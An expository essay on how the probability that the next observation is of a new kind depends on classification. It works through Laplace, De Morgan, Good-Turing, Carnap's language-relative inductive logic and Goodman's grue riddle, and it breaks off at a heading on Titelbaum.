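# How the probability of a new kind of event depends on the way events are classified

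## Assigning a probability to a kind of event not yet seen

Statisticians have several rules for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has recorded. An ecologist might use one to decide whether another week of trapping is likely to turn up a new species. The rules use the number of observations of each kind, so someone must first decide which observations belong together. Classifying the same observations differently can change the estimated probability.

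*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) introduces the problem with a traveller in new terrain who expects some familiar animals, such as black crows, and then meets a giant panda. She had never thought of pandas, so she had given them no probability, not even zero. Such cases are awkward for Bayesian inference, which treats learning as revising probabilities in the light of evidence. In a simple version of the theory, a person lists every possible outcome, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities as observations come in. An outcome missing from the list has no probability to revise, so this version does not explain how to assign a probability to a kind of event that no one had thought of.

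Part of the answer is to assign the probability to a more general statement. Before the traveller has thought of pandas, she cannot assign a probability to "the next animal is a panda", but she can assign one to "the next animal is unlike any I have seen here". If she has already seen a great variety of animals in the region, she has more reason to expect another new kind, and less reason to expect any particular species again.

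A *kind* is a class of observations that someone treats as the same when making predictions. A *classification* assigns every possible observation to exactly one kind. The *novelty probability* is the probability that the next observation belongs to a kind not yet observed. A *rule of succession*, a name Zabell traces to the English logician John Venn, is a formula that turns past counts into a probability for each possible next outcome. A sequence of observations is *exchangeable* when its probability does not depend on the order of its outcomes, so that crow, crow, magpie is as probable as magpie, crow, crow. All the calculations that follow assume exchangeability.

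### Laplace's rule and De Morgan's extra slot

The classical rule of succession comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened n times in N trials, the rule gives it a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 2) of happening on the next. That version has two outcomes, the event happening or not happening. With t possible kinds, of which the j-th has turned up n_j times in N observations, the probability that the next observation is of kind j is

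(n_j + 1)/(N + t).

The formula works as if the observer had seen each kind once before starting to count. The English logician W. E. Johnson later derived it from the assumption that all possible lists of counts are equally probable beforehand.

Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(N + t) to a kind that is on the list but has not yet been observed. It leaves no probability for the panda, which was never on the list, because the probabilities of the t listed kinds already add up to one.

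Richard Price, who wrote an appendix to Thomas Bayes's essay of 1764, had come close to this difficulty. He imagined a die with an unknown number of sides and remarked that the first throw shows only that the die has the side thrown. His calculations, though, covered only cases where the same result kept recurring or where he knew in advance that there were two categories. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan went further. He was one of the few people in Britain who had read Laplace closely, and Zabell (2012), in *De Morgan and Laplace*, describes how he wrote a long encyclopedia article on probability in 1836–7, taking the rule for many categories from Laplace's earlier papers. To it De Morgan added the case of an observer who has seen t sorts and allows that "there may be sorts not yet come out". His rule adds one slot, for "something new". The probability of a known kind j becomes

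(n_j + 1)/(N + t + 1),

and the new slot gets 1/(N + t + 1).

Suppose a birdwatcher knows of three species in a wood, and her first 20 sightings are 12 of one, 6 of another and 2 of the third. Laplace's rule gives the three species probabilities of 13/23, 7/23 and 3/23 for the next sighting. De Morgan's rule gives them 13/24, 7/24 and 3/24, and leaves 1/24 for a bird of some fourth species.

De Morgan did not explain clearly why the extra slot should have this size. It is also not obvious that the rule is consistent, meaning that its predictions at successive steps fit together into a single assignment of probabilities to whole sequences. Zabell uses an urn to show that it is. The urn starts with t balls of different colours, one for each known kind, and one black ball, which he calls the mutator. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another. If the drawn ball was coloured,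 the added ball has the same colour, and if it was black, the added ball has a colour not yet in the urn.

After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, one of which is black. Drawing the black ball means that a colour outside the known ones has appeared, so the chance of a new colour is 1/(N + t + 1). A colour that was there at the start and has been drawn n_j times now has n_j + 1 balls. Both of De Morgan's probabilities follow from these counts, and they must be consistent because a real urn could generate the whole sequence. A colour that entered during the drawing has one ball fewer than an original colour drawn the same number of times, because it had no ball in the urn at the start.

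The meaning of t and the weight of the black ball are still open to choice. De Morgan took t to be the number of kinds in the sample so far, which grows as new kinds appear, but Zabell fixes it at the number of kinds known before sampling began, as the urn requires. Zabell also lets the black ball count as θ balls, where θ is any positive number, so the chance of drawing it becomes θ/(N + t + θ). De Morgan's rule is the case θ = 1.

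### The Good-Turing estimate

De Morgan's rule fits poorly with the traveller's experience because, once t and θ are fixed, the chance of drawing the black ball depends only on the number of observations. For a traveller who knew no local species beforehand and has seen 20 animals, the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is 1/21, whether the 20 were all crows or belonged to 20 different species.

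While breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, Alan Turing noticed that the pattern of counts across all kinds carries information that rules like Laplace's don't use. Zabell illustrates this with a die that favours one unknown face and gives the other five equal probabilities. If face 1 comes up 20 times in 100 throws and each of the other faces comes up 16 times, face 1 looks like the favoured one and its estimated probability is about 0.2. If face 1 again comes up 20 times but face 2 comes up 40 times, then face 2 is the favoured one. The remaining 60 throws should be shared equally among the other five faces, so the estimate for face 1 drops to 0.12.

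Turing's statistical assistant, I. J. Good, published the resulting method after the war. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, credits Turing with the central formula and estimates the novelty probability as

n₁/N,

where n₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample. Such kinds are called singletons. The estimate needs no list of kinds and no figure for how many there are.

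*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) points to an interpretation that explains the role of singletons, which statisticians call leave-one-out. Suppose we set aside one observation and treat the other N − 1 as the past. The observation we set aside would have been new exactly when none of the others matches it, that is, when it is a singleton. If we repeat this for each observation, the share that would have been new is n₁/N. Exchangeability makes this procedure fair, since any of the observations could equally well have come last.

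Suppose a kind has true probability p. It is absent from N independent draws with probability (1 − p)^N, so on average it contributes p(1 − p)^N to the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the kinds that the sample has missed. The same kind appears exactly once in N + 1 draws with probability (N + 1)p(1 − p)^N, which is N + 1 times its average contribution to the missing mass, whatever the value of p. Summing over all kinds shows that the expected missing mass after N draws exactly equals the expected number of singletons in N + 1 draws, divided by N + 1. For large N, this can be approximated by replacing the expected number of singletons with the number actually observed, and N + 1 with N, as Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet set out in their review, *Bayesian nonparametric inference for "species-sampling" problems*.

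The University of Pennsylvania course page *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* tests this estimate in a small simulation, drawing five samples of 100 random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. The samples contain 86, 96, 92, 84 and 90 singletons, so the estimated novelty probabilities run from 0.84 to 0.96. Each sample has between 92 and 98 distinct values, so the true probabilities are all close to 0.9. None of the five estimates is exact, but their average is just under 0.9.

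That is a favourable case, with many singletons and independent draws. Good warns that the method becomes less reliable as n₁ gets smaller. The course page adds that the sampling assumption may fail where animals run in herds or flocks. A passing flock of forty starlings adds forty to the count but no singleton, even if starlings hardly ever visit the area. Order matters in such a record, so exchangeability describes it poorly.

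### Ten observations

A sequence from Zabell's paper is short enough to check by hand:

5, 2, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 1, 2.

The numerals are only labels, like the names of species, so their size doesn't matter. In the ten observations, kinds 1 and 2 appear three times each, kind 5 twice, and kinds 3 and 6 once each. Five kinds have appeared, and two of them are singletons. Kind 4 is missing, but only an observer with a list of six kinds would notice.

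| Rule | Kinds counted in t | Novelty probability |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | all six labels, listed in advance | 1/16 ≈ 0.06 |
| De Morgan | all six labels, listed in advance | 2/17 ≈ 0.12 |
| De Morgan | the five kinds in the sample | 1/16 ≈ 0.06 |
| De Morgan | none | 1/11 ≈ 0.09 |
| Good-Turing | no list needed | 2/10 = 0.2 |

In the second row, half of the novelty probability belongs to kind 4, which is on the list but has not appeared, and the other half to kinds outside the list. The traveller's situation is closest to the last two rows, since she had no list of the local species. With t = 0 the urn starts with only the black ball, so the first draw is certain to bring a new colour. After ten draws the chances are 3/11 for each of kinds 1 and 2, 2/11 for kind 5, 1/11 for each of kinds 3 and 6, and 1/11 for something new.

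The Good-Turing figure is more than twice as large because this sample is more varied than De Morgan's urn would usually produce. The chance of a new colour in that urn is 1 on the first draw, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, so ten draws produce about 2.9 colours on average, while this sample has five. If the black ball had a weight of 2.5, ten draws would produce about 4.5 colours on average, and the probability of a new colour on the next draw would be 2.5/12.5, or 0.2, the same as Good-Turing. De Morgan's proposal gives no rule for choosing the weight.

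The sample is too small to show that 0.2 is right and 1/11 wrong. It has only two singletons, and other parts of Good's method give very poor estimates from so few observations. His general formula estimates the combined probability of all kinds seen exactly r times as (r + 1) times the number of kinds seen r + 1 times, divided by N. Unadjusted, it gives 0.6 to kind 5, which appeared twice, and zero to kinds 1 and 2, the most common in the sample. Balocchi and colleagues call such zeros absurd. Good recommended smoothing the counts before using them, but ten observations provide too few counts to smooth with any confidence.

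More data of the same sort would ease the statistical trouble, but it would not supply the judgments of sameness that both calculations also need. Ten observations make 45 pairs, and someone had to judge that seven of those pairs match and the other 38 do not before writing down the counts 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The traveller, for example, must already have decided whether two birds that differ a little in plumage are one species or two. If she classed the third and sixth observations as the same kind, there would be no singletons and the Good-Turing estimate would fall from 0.2 to zero. De Morgan's estimate would still be 1/11, but it would be the probability of a different event, because "new" would have a different meaning.

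## Carnap's probabilities relative to a language

Reclassifying the ten observations changed the event as well as the estimate. A harder case is one where the estimate changes but the event stays the same. In the German-born philosopher Rudolf Carnap's first published system of inductive logic, adding an unrelated word to the vocabulary can change the probability that the next object lacks a certain property. A method of inference has *language dependence* when describing the same facts with different basic predicates changes its answers.

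Carnap's 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic* separates two meanings of "probability". One is long-run frequency, which only observation can settle. The other is degree of confirmation, a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. If the evidence entails the hypothesis, the degree is 1, and Carnap thought of lower degrees as partial entailment. He wanted rules that would determine the degree solely from the meanings of the sentences stating the hypothesis and the evidence. For that he needed a complete list of possibilities, which he took from a language.

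### State-descriptions and structure-descriptions

Carnap's languages contain names for individuals and basic predicates, such as "is blue". A *state-description* specifies whether each basic predicate applies to each named individual, so it describes the world as fully as the language allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses a language with four individuals and one predicate, B. Each individual either is or is not B, so there are 2⁴ = 16 state-descriptions.

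Carnap rejected giving all state-descriptions the same probability because it makes learning from experience impossible. Suppose a language has 101 individuals, and the first hundred have all turned out to be B. Only two state-descriptions fit this evidence, one in which the last individual is B and one in which it is not. The probability that the last individual is B is therefore 1/2, and it would also be 1/2 if none of the first hundred had been B.

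Carnap therefore grouped the state-descriptions that share a *structure-description*, which specifies how many individuals have each property but not which ones. The sixteen state-descriptions above fall into five groups, with four, three, two, one and no Bs, which have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 members respectively. He gave each group the same probability and divided it equally among the members. "All four are B" therefore gets 1/5, while each arrangement of three Bs and one non-B gets 1/20. Because a uniform state-description starts with a higher probability than a mixed one, a run of Bs can raise the probability of another B.

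Equal shares within a group make the sequence exchangeable, and Carnap found the reasons for this compelling. But he said that only the consequences of using equal shares between groups could justify doing so. He called the resulting measure of confirmation c*.

With five individuals there are six groups, each with probability 1/6. The state-description in which all five are B is the only one in its group, so its probability is 1/6. The one in which the first four are B and the fifth is not belongs to a group of five, so its probability is 1/30. The probability that the first four are B is the sum of these, 1/5. Given four Bs, the probability that the fifth individual is not B is 1/30 divided by 1/5, or 1/6. Laplace's rule for two outcomes gives the same result.

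### Q-predicates and width

Carnap used the term *Q-predicate* for a combination that affirms or denies each of a language's basic predicates. A language with p basic predicates has k = 2^p Q-predicates. For example, the predicates B and C give four: both apply, only B applies, only C applies, or neither applies. Every individual satisfies exactly one Q-predicate, so the Q-predicates form a classification. Splitting one or more kinds in a classification produces a *finer* classification, and the original is *coarser*. The Q-predicates give the finest classification that the language can express.

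Any other property that we can define from the basic predicates with "and", "or" and "not" covers some number of these finest kinds, and Carnap called that number the property's *width*. In the language with B and C, "B" has width 2, "B and C" has width 1, and "B or C" has width 3. The relative width is the width divided by k.

Carnap regarded the neglect of width as one of the decisive defects of classical probability theory. Laplace gave every property a probability of 1/2 before observation. But in a language with three predicates, having all three has a relative width of 1/8 and having at least one has a relative width of 7/8, so it would be odd to give them the same probability. Laplace's rule of succession for two outcomes also contradicts itself when applied to different properties. After four Bs, it gives "not B" a probability of 1/6. If "not B" consists of two separate kinds, the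 rule gives each of them 1/6 too, which makes the probability of "not B" 1/3.

The formula for c* follows from counting. Suppose s individuals are distributed over the k finest kinds, with s₁ in the first, s₂ in the second and so on. There are (s + k − 1)!/(s!(k − 1)!) structure-descriptions, and the one that fits these counts contains s!/(s₁!s₂!…s_k!) state-descriptions. Each of these state-descriptions therefore has the probability

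s₁!s₂!…s_k!(k − 1)!/(s + k − 1)!.

Now add one more individual of the i-th kind. In the numerator s_i! becomes (s_i + 1)!, which multiplies it by s_i + 1, and the denominator grows by a factor of s + k. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives the chance that the next individual is of the i-th kind, (s_i + 1)/(s + k). For a property M that covers w_M of the finest kinds, of which s_M instances have turned up, we add these chances together:

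c* = (s_M + w_M)/(s + k).

For a single finest kind, this is Laplace's rule for many categories, with k in place of t. The difference is that Carnap generates the list of kinds from the vocabulary, whereas the birdwatcher had to bring her own list of species.

### Adding an irrelevant predicate

Suppose we observe four objects and all are B. If B is the only predicate, then k = 2 and "not B" has width 1, so the probability that the next object is not B is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 1/6, as before. Now add a predicate C unrelated to B, for instance "has a scratch on its underside". There are now four finest kinds, and "not B" covers two of them. The probability rises to (0 + 2)/(4 + 4) = 1/4, although nobody has checked for scratches and the hypothesis is not about them.

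The probability changes because c*, like Laplace's rule, in effect adds one imaginary observation of each finest kind. Adding C doubles the imaginary observations from two to four, while the number of real observations stays the same. A second irrelevant predicate raises the probability to 1/3, and a third raises it to 2/5. As the vocabulary grows, the probability approaches 1/2, its value before any observations, so with a rich enough vocabulary the four Bs have almost no effect on it.

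Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, works through a similar case without the formula, by listing all sixteen state-descriptions for two objects and two predicates. If the first object has the property that one of the predicates expresses, the second has it with probability 3/5. In a language with only that predicate, the probability would be 2/3.

Carnap acknowledged this dependence in his 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability* (p. 279). In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that degree of confirmation is relative to the evidence and, "like all semantical concepts, also with respect to the language system". On this view 1/6 and 1/4 do not contradict each other, because they are values of two different functions, one for each language. This is consistent but gives little help to someone who has to act. Carnap interpreted these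 probabilities as fair betting odds. A ticket that pays £1 if the fifth object is not B is therefore worth about 17p under the first language and 25p under the second, although the outcome of the bet does not depend on which language the buyer uses.

As a safeguard, Carnap required a language to be complete, meaning that its basic predicates could together express every qualitative property of the individuals under study. Nobody could later add an irrelevant predicate to such a language, because there would be none left to add.

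*Descriptive completeness and inductive methods* (1964) uses the idea to defend c* against the American philosopher Wesley Salmon, who had shown that c* gives incompatible results for the same sentences in languages with different predicates. According to the paper, this happens only when at least one of the languages is not complete enough, and a rule can always select the more complete language or a third that is more complete than either. Suppose one speaker has the predicates B and C and gets 1/4, while another has B, D and E and gets 1/3. They could pool their predicates and agree on 2/5.

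That would settle the disagreement between these two speakers, but a third speaker with another predicate, F, could reopen it. Each time the speakers pool their vocabularies, the probability moves closer to 1/2, and they can't tell from the vocabulary whether any properties remain unnamed. A traveller who may still meet a giant panda can't be sure that her predicates are complete.

Adding a new predicate later changes the prediction c* gives for every property whose observed frequency differs from its relative width. It also changes the probabilities assigned before any observation. For example, the probability that the first four objects are all B falls from 1/5 in the language with B alone to 1/7 once C is added. Ordinary Bayesian learning cannot account for this revision, because the observer has replaced one probability function with another without learning anything about the objects.

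### The λ-continuum

In 1952 Carnap published a whole family of methods, the λ-continuum, of which c* is one member. The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for a number that is zero or larger, and the probability that the next individual has M is

(s_M + λ·w_M/k)/(s + λ).

Here λ is the total number of imaginary observations, which the formula divides equally among the finest kinds. Setting λ equal to k gives c*, and setting it to zero gives the *straight rule*, which takes the observed frequency as the probability. If λ grows without limit, the actual observations lose all influence and the probability stays at the relative width. At that time Carnap compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner may exchange for one that works better.

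We can now fix λ at 2 whatever the vocabulary. With B as the only predicate, the probability that the next object is not B is (0 + 2·1/2)/(4 + 2) = 1/6. After adding C, it is (0 + 2·2/4)/(4 + 2), which is also 1/6. The probability stays the same because C splits every kind in two, so "not B" still covers half of the kinds, and λ, the number of imaginary observations, is still 2.

But a classification can also become finer in only one place. Suppose that B means "blue" and that the language starts with two basic kinds, "blue" and "not blue". If we split "not blue" into "green" and "neither blue nor green", it covers two of the three basic kinds, and its probability after four blue objects is (0 + 2·2/3)/(4 + 2) = 2/9. If we instead split "blue" into "light blue" and "dark blue" and leave "not blue" undivided, the probability of "not blue" is 1/9.

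The table gives the probability that the fifth object is not B, after four Bs, for c* and for two fixed values of λ.

| Language | c* | λ = 2 | λ = 0 (straight rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and not-B only | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| One irrelevant predicate added | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Two irrelevant predicates added | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Not-B split into two basic kinds | 2/7 | 2/9 | 0 |
| B split into two basic kinds | 1/7 | 1/9 | 0 |

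All three methods give the same answers if we rename the individuals, or if we exchange the basic predicates for others that produce the same finest kinds. For instance, replacing C with a predicate meaning "B and C both apply, or neither does" gives the same four finest kinds in a different order. Splitting kinds generally changes c*. With λ fixed at a positive number, the answers stay the same if a refinement splits every kind into the same number of parts, but not if it splits some kinds more than others. Only the straight rule gives the same answers under every refinement, and it gives probability zero to a kind that nobody has observed.

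Logicians have since made one of these kinds of stability into a formal principle. Kließ and Paris (2013), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, study what they call Unary Language Invariance, which requires a family of probability functions, one for each finite set of one-place predicates. Whenever one language contains another, their functions must agree on every sentence of the smaller language, and swapping predicates throughout a sentence must not change its probability. Kließ and Paris note that without this last condition the principle would be trivial, because one could extend a simple probability function to larger languages in arbitrary ways.

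c* fails the test because its probability for four Bs falls from 1/5 to 1/7, while the methods with a fixed λ pass it. But the principle only concerns languages that grow by new yes-or-no predicates, each of which splits all the finest kinds in two. So it does not rule out the change from 1/6 to 2/9, which came from splitting a single kind.

### Widths and distances in a quality space

That change arises because the λ-continuum gives every basic kind equal weight, however much each one covers. In his last system, published after his death in 1970, Carnap instead weighted kinds by how much they cover. Maher (2010) explains and defends this system in *Explication of Inductive Probability*. The system's basic properties come in families, such as colours or shapes, and each individual has exactly one property from each family. All the members of a family must concern the same respect of comparison.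 Carnap also used this requirement to exclude the mixture of colour and time that Nelson Goodman had devised as a puzzle about induction.

Behind each family lies a space whose points are the most specific properties of that sort, such as exact shades. A basic property like "red" occupies a region of the space, and its width, written γ (gamma), is the share of the space that the region fills. The probability that the next individual has the i-th property is then

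(s_i + λγ_i)/(s + λ),

which *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) calls a generalized rule of succession. In Maher's example the space of colours is a cube whose axes measure the saturation of red, green and blue. If the red region fills a twentieth of the cube, red has a width of 1/20.

Splitting a property no longer changes its probability, because the widths of the parts add up to the width of the whole. If "not blue" fills half the space and λ is 2, its probability after four blue objects is 1/6, whether or not the language has a separate word for green. Maher points out that adding further families, such as shapes, also leaves the old values unchanged, because Carnap designed the system that way. An observer could start with a small vocabulary and extend it later, without knowing that the original one was complete.

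Carnap also used distances in the space to represent similarity. In the formula above, observing a red object does not favour orange over blue, although orange is much closer to red. His fuller version adds a parameter for the similarity between two properties, so that observing one can count more strongly towards those similar to it. An unseen shade close to familiar ones could then have a different probability from a remote shade of the same width.

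All this requires a geometry, and there may be more than one to choose from. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides of up to 2 cm, and we call a square small if its side is at most 1 cm. The small squares occupy half the space if we represent squares by the lengths of their sides, but a quarter if we represent them by their areas, which run from 0 to 4 cm². After four small squares, with λ at 2, the probability that the next is large is (0 + 2·1/2)/6 = 1/6 in the first space and (0 + 2·3/4)/6 = 1/4 in the second. These are the same two numbers that the irrelevant predicate produced under c*. The choice of space also affects distances. Squares with sides of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cm are equally spaced by side, but by area the second is closer to the first than to the third.

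Maher accepts that different representations generally give different widths, and mentions that Carnap described a colour space other than the cube. He expects any natural representation to agree well enough with our vague sense of how probable a property is before observation. If one does not, he thinks we should choose another that does. In that case we are using our sense of the probabilities to choose the geometry, so the geometry cannot be an independent source for them.

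Maher also rejects the charge that the system is relative to a language, since its probabilities attach to propositions and not to sentences. He is right that translating the evidence into French would change nothing, but the choice between side and area is not a matter of translation. In Carnap's late system, probabilities no longer depend on how finely we divide a space or how many other families we mention, but they still depend on how we classify events, through the geometry of the space.

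Whether that is an improvement depends on the subject. Experiments on which shades people find similar could give some reason to prefer one colour space over another. But the traveller would need a space of all possible animals and a way to measure how much of it the local species fill, and it is hard to see what observation could provide either.

### Salmon's and Hacking's search for invariance

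In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), Salmon required that any rule for estimating a long-run frequency from an observed one be independent of language. His *criterion of linguistic invariance* forbids a rule to give conflicting answers when we state the same information in different languages. The estimates must also meet what he called normalizing conditions. They cannot be negative, and for kinds that exclude each other and leave nothing out, they must add up to one. Salmon argued that these requirements lead to contradictions for every rule except the straight rule, which the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defended.

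A short calculation shows how much the demand for invariance excludes. Suppose the estimate for a kind depends only on how often it has turned up and on the total number of observations, s. Johnson and Carnap made a similar assumption, which *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* calls Johnson's sufficientness postulate, but they let the answer vary with the number of kinds, which a language-independent rule cannot do. Write f(m) for the estimate when the kind has turned up m times. If we merge two kinds with counts m and n, the estimate for the merged kind must equal the sum of the separate estimates:

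f(m + n) = f(m) + f(n).

If neither kind has turned up, this gives f(0) = 2f(0), so f(0) must be zero. Since all the estimates add up to one, f(s) must be 1, and the only solution is f(m) = m/s. The straight rule is therefore the only rule of this type unaffected by merging or splitting kinds, but it gives an estimate of zero for every kind not yet observed. Carnap objected in 1945 that if we use the observed frequency as a probability, three observations that all agree make it certain that the fourth will agree too. This objection rules out the straight rule for anyone who wants a novelty probability, because the rule never allows for a new kind. Even Salmon had to restrict the predicates to which the straight rule applies to keep it free of contradiction.

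The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking tried to keep Carnap's probabilities while removing their dependence on language. In 1969 he observed that Carnap's later systems still depended on which properties one called primitive. He connected this with a different complaint, that Carnap's systems assign a degree of confirmation to every hypothesis on every body of evidence, even when the evidence gives no basis for one. Hacking proposed that the degree should exist only where the evidence bears on the hypothesis, and he constructed relativized versions of Carnap's systems that do not depend on any choice of primitive predicates or properties.

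Hacking's proposal avoids the straight rule's assignment of zero to every kind of event not yet observed, but it leaves some questions without a numerical answer. That may be acceptable, since 1/6 and 1/4 were both answers to a question about which the observer knew very little. The proposal also makes more depend on the judgment of relevance. The traveller has to decide whether her record of crows and magpies bears on the chance of meeting a giant panda at all. If she thinks it does not, she gets no probability. Otherwise, she still has to say whether the birds count as evidence about animals of the region, animals large enough to notice, or animals with black in their colouring.

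## Goodman's riddle and the limits of language-independent inference

Adding an irrelevant predicate to Carnap's language raised a probability from 1/6 to 1/4. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found predicates that can lower a probability from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on the same evidence.

Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, describes someone who draws a marble from a bowl on each of ninety-nine days, up to and including VE Day, and gets a red one every time. We would expect the next day's marble to be red too. Goodman writes R for "is red" and introduces another predicate, S. A marble drawn by VE Day is S if it is red, and a marble drawn later is S if it is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are both R and S. But the hundredth marble cannot be both, so we cannot expect it to resemble the others in both respects.

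If R is the only predicate in the language, Carnap's c* gives the hundredth marble a probability of (99 + 1)/(99 + 2) = 100/101 of being red. If S is the only predicate, c* gives the same 100/101 to S, which leaves 1/101 for red. Goodman points out that Carnap's widths do not favour R over S, because all basic predicates have the same width. The theories Goodman was criticising also required basic predicates to be logically independent. This rules out a language with both R and S, but a language with S alone is as admissible as one with R alone.

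Pooling the vocabularies does not help either. Suppose the language contains R and a predicate D, "drawn by VE Day". These generate four finest kinds, and S and D would generate the same four, so c* no longer depends on the choice between R and S. But all ninety-nine marbles belong to the kind "red and drawn by VE Day". A later marble must belong to one of two kinds that have no instances yet, and c* gives each of them 1/103. The probability that a later marble is red is therefore 1/2. The two speakers now agree, but only because the first ninety-nine marbles have taught neither of them anything about later ones.

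In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman used emeralds instead of marbles. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t has not arrived, also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two hypotheses disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before t.

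The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but that is not enough reason to reject the word, because "green" can also be defined in a way that mentions one. Goodman also defined *bleen*, which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green" and "blue". For her, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t. Exchanging "grue" and "bleen" gives her definition of "blue".

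The 1946 paper also has an example about what counts as one observation. A machine tosses out a ball every minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, we would be fairly confident that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. Goodman uses a theory by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim for his calculation, but c* leads to the same difficulty. If each toss is an individual, c* gives this prediction a probability of 65/98 × 66/99 × 33/100, or about 0.15. If each group of three tosses is an individual, and the predicate is "non-red, non-red, red", all thirty-two observed individuals satisfy the predicate, and the probability is 33/34, or about 0.97.

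Goodman argues against always including the order of the tosses in the evidence, because patterns are too easy to find. Even if the first ninety-six tosses had no regularity, we could treat the whole series as one individual and predict that the next ninety-six tosses will repeat it exactly. Hempel and Oppenheim's theory would give that prediction the highest possible degree of confirmation, and c* would give it 2/3. And if we included everything we had observed, such as the date of each toss, no pattern could ever repeat.

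### Sorting the next animal

Goodman's construction applies directly to the novelty probability. Suppose the traveller's first 20 animals are 14 crows, 5 magpies and a grey heron. She could have sorted them by species or by colouring (black, black-and-white, and grey). Either way, the counts are 14, 5 and 1. Then she meets a giant panda, which is a new species but has a familiar colouring.

We can do the same with any sample and any next observation, because some description always fits the next observation and none of the earlier ones, if only its date or its place in the sequence. Consider two classifications that sort everything outside this description as before. One puts whatever fits the description into a separate kind, which makes the next observation new, and the other puts it into a kind that has already appeared, which makes the next observation old. Since no earlier observation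 fits the description, both classifications sort all the past observations in the same way.

If the description is "comes after the twentieth animal", we know the result before the next animal appears.

| How the traveller sorts | Counts so far | A panda as the 21st animal | Good-Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By species | 14, 5, 1 | new | 1/20 |
| By colouring | 14, 5, 1 | old | 1/20 |
| By species up to the 20th animal, with all later animals in one further kind | 14, 5, 1 | new, as any animal would be | 1/20 |
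| By species up to the 20th animal, with all later animals added to the crows | 14, 5, 1 | old, as any animal would be | 1/20 |

The Good-Turing estimate is 1/20 in every row because it depends only on the counts, even though the event is certain in the third row and impossible in the fourth.

These last two classifications arguably break the assumption of exchangeability, since anyone who knows how they work knows that the twenty-first position is special. This is a good reason not to apply the estimate to them, but it does not come from the past sorting, which is the same in all four rows. It also does not help the traveller choose between species and colouring, since he or she could reasonably regard the sequence as exchangeable under either.

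Twenty observations make 190 pairs, and the past sorting determines which of them match. The twenty-first observation adds 20 more pairs, one with each earlier animal, and the past sorting does not determine whether any of these match. It therefore cannot determine whether the next animal is of a new kind, or which event a probability calculated from the counts applies to. Some ways of continuing may still be more reasonable than others. Goodman thought it obvious that we expect the next marble to be red. He called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support the prediction of further instances, and his riddle is how to tell which predicates are projectible.

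### Entrenchment and qualitative predicates

Goodman's own answer was to look at how people have used the predicates. A predicate is *entrenched* to the extent that people have made predictions with it, or with other predicates that apply to the same things. If two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, we should prefer the one with the much better entrenched predicate. People have often made predictions with "green" and almost never with "grue", so entrenchment distinguishes between them even though each can be defined from the other.

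The main objection is that a long history of use may reflect a long-standing mistake. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives the example of Lavoisier, who introduced the term "oxygen" in the late eighteenth century as part of a theory he hoped would replace the phlogiston theory. Chemists had used "phlogiston" for longer, but that didn't help them tell which term belonged in the true laws of chemistry. Titelbaum uses the example against the idea that entrenched words pick out natural properties, but it also counts against Goodman's rule. Goodman could reply that the rule only compares hypotheses that fit the evidence, so the phlogiston theory would lose once experiments had contradicted it, but until then the rule would have favoured the false theory.

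Entrenchment also gives little guidance on newly coined categories. When the traveller first invents a name for pandas, nobody she knows has made a prediction with it. Goodman allowed a new predicate to inherit some entrenchment from suitably related older ones, so the new name could inherit some from the names of other species. But people have long made predictions about colouring too, so predicates for colouring are also entrenched. Entrenchment therefore gives her a reason to reject the last two rows of the table, but no clear reason to choose between the first two.

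Carnap first replied to Goodman in 1947 by restricting inductive logic to purely qualitative predicates, whose meanings do not involve any particular individual, time or place. This restriction admits "red" and excludes S. Goodman objected that whether a predicate seems qualitative depends on the words one starts with, as "grue" and "bleen" show. Carnap's defenders can answer that we can see whether an emerald is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. But what we can see depends on our senses, which do not always group things in ways useful for prediction. Titelbaum points out that "odourless" must have seemed a natural category for much of human history, yet the chemicals people can smell have almost nothing in common scientifically.

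In his late work, Carnap contrasted "descriptional" predicates, such as "green", with mixed "descriptional-locational" ones, such as "grue". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he saw Goodman's problem as an important problem of applied inductive logic, and as a pragmatic question about which linguistic framework to use for inductive reasoning. He thereby acknowledged that inductive logic does not itself determine which vocabulary to use.

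A general ban on predicates that involve places or times would exclude too much. In Aristotle's physics, the natural motion of an inanimate object is in a straight line below the Moon and in a circle above it. Newton and others had to discover that the same laws hold everywhere, so a rule adopted before any observation could hardly have ruled out Aristotle's category. Titelbaum also mentions the predicate "at home", which applied to three different places during his years as a graduate student but was still a good basis for predicting where he would be at the end of the day. The ban also would not help the traveller choose between species and colouring, since neither involves a place or a time.

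### Titelbaum's general result

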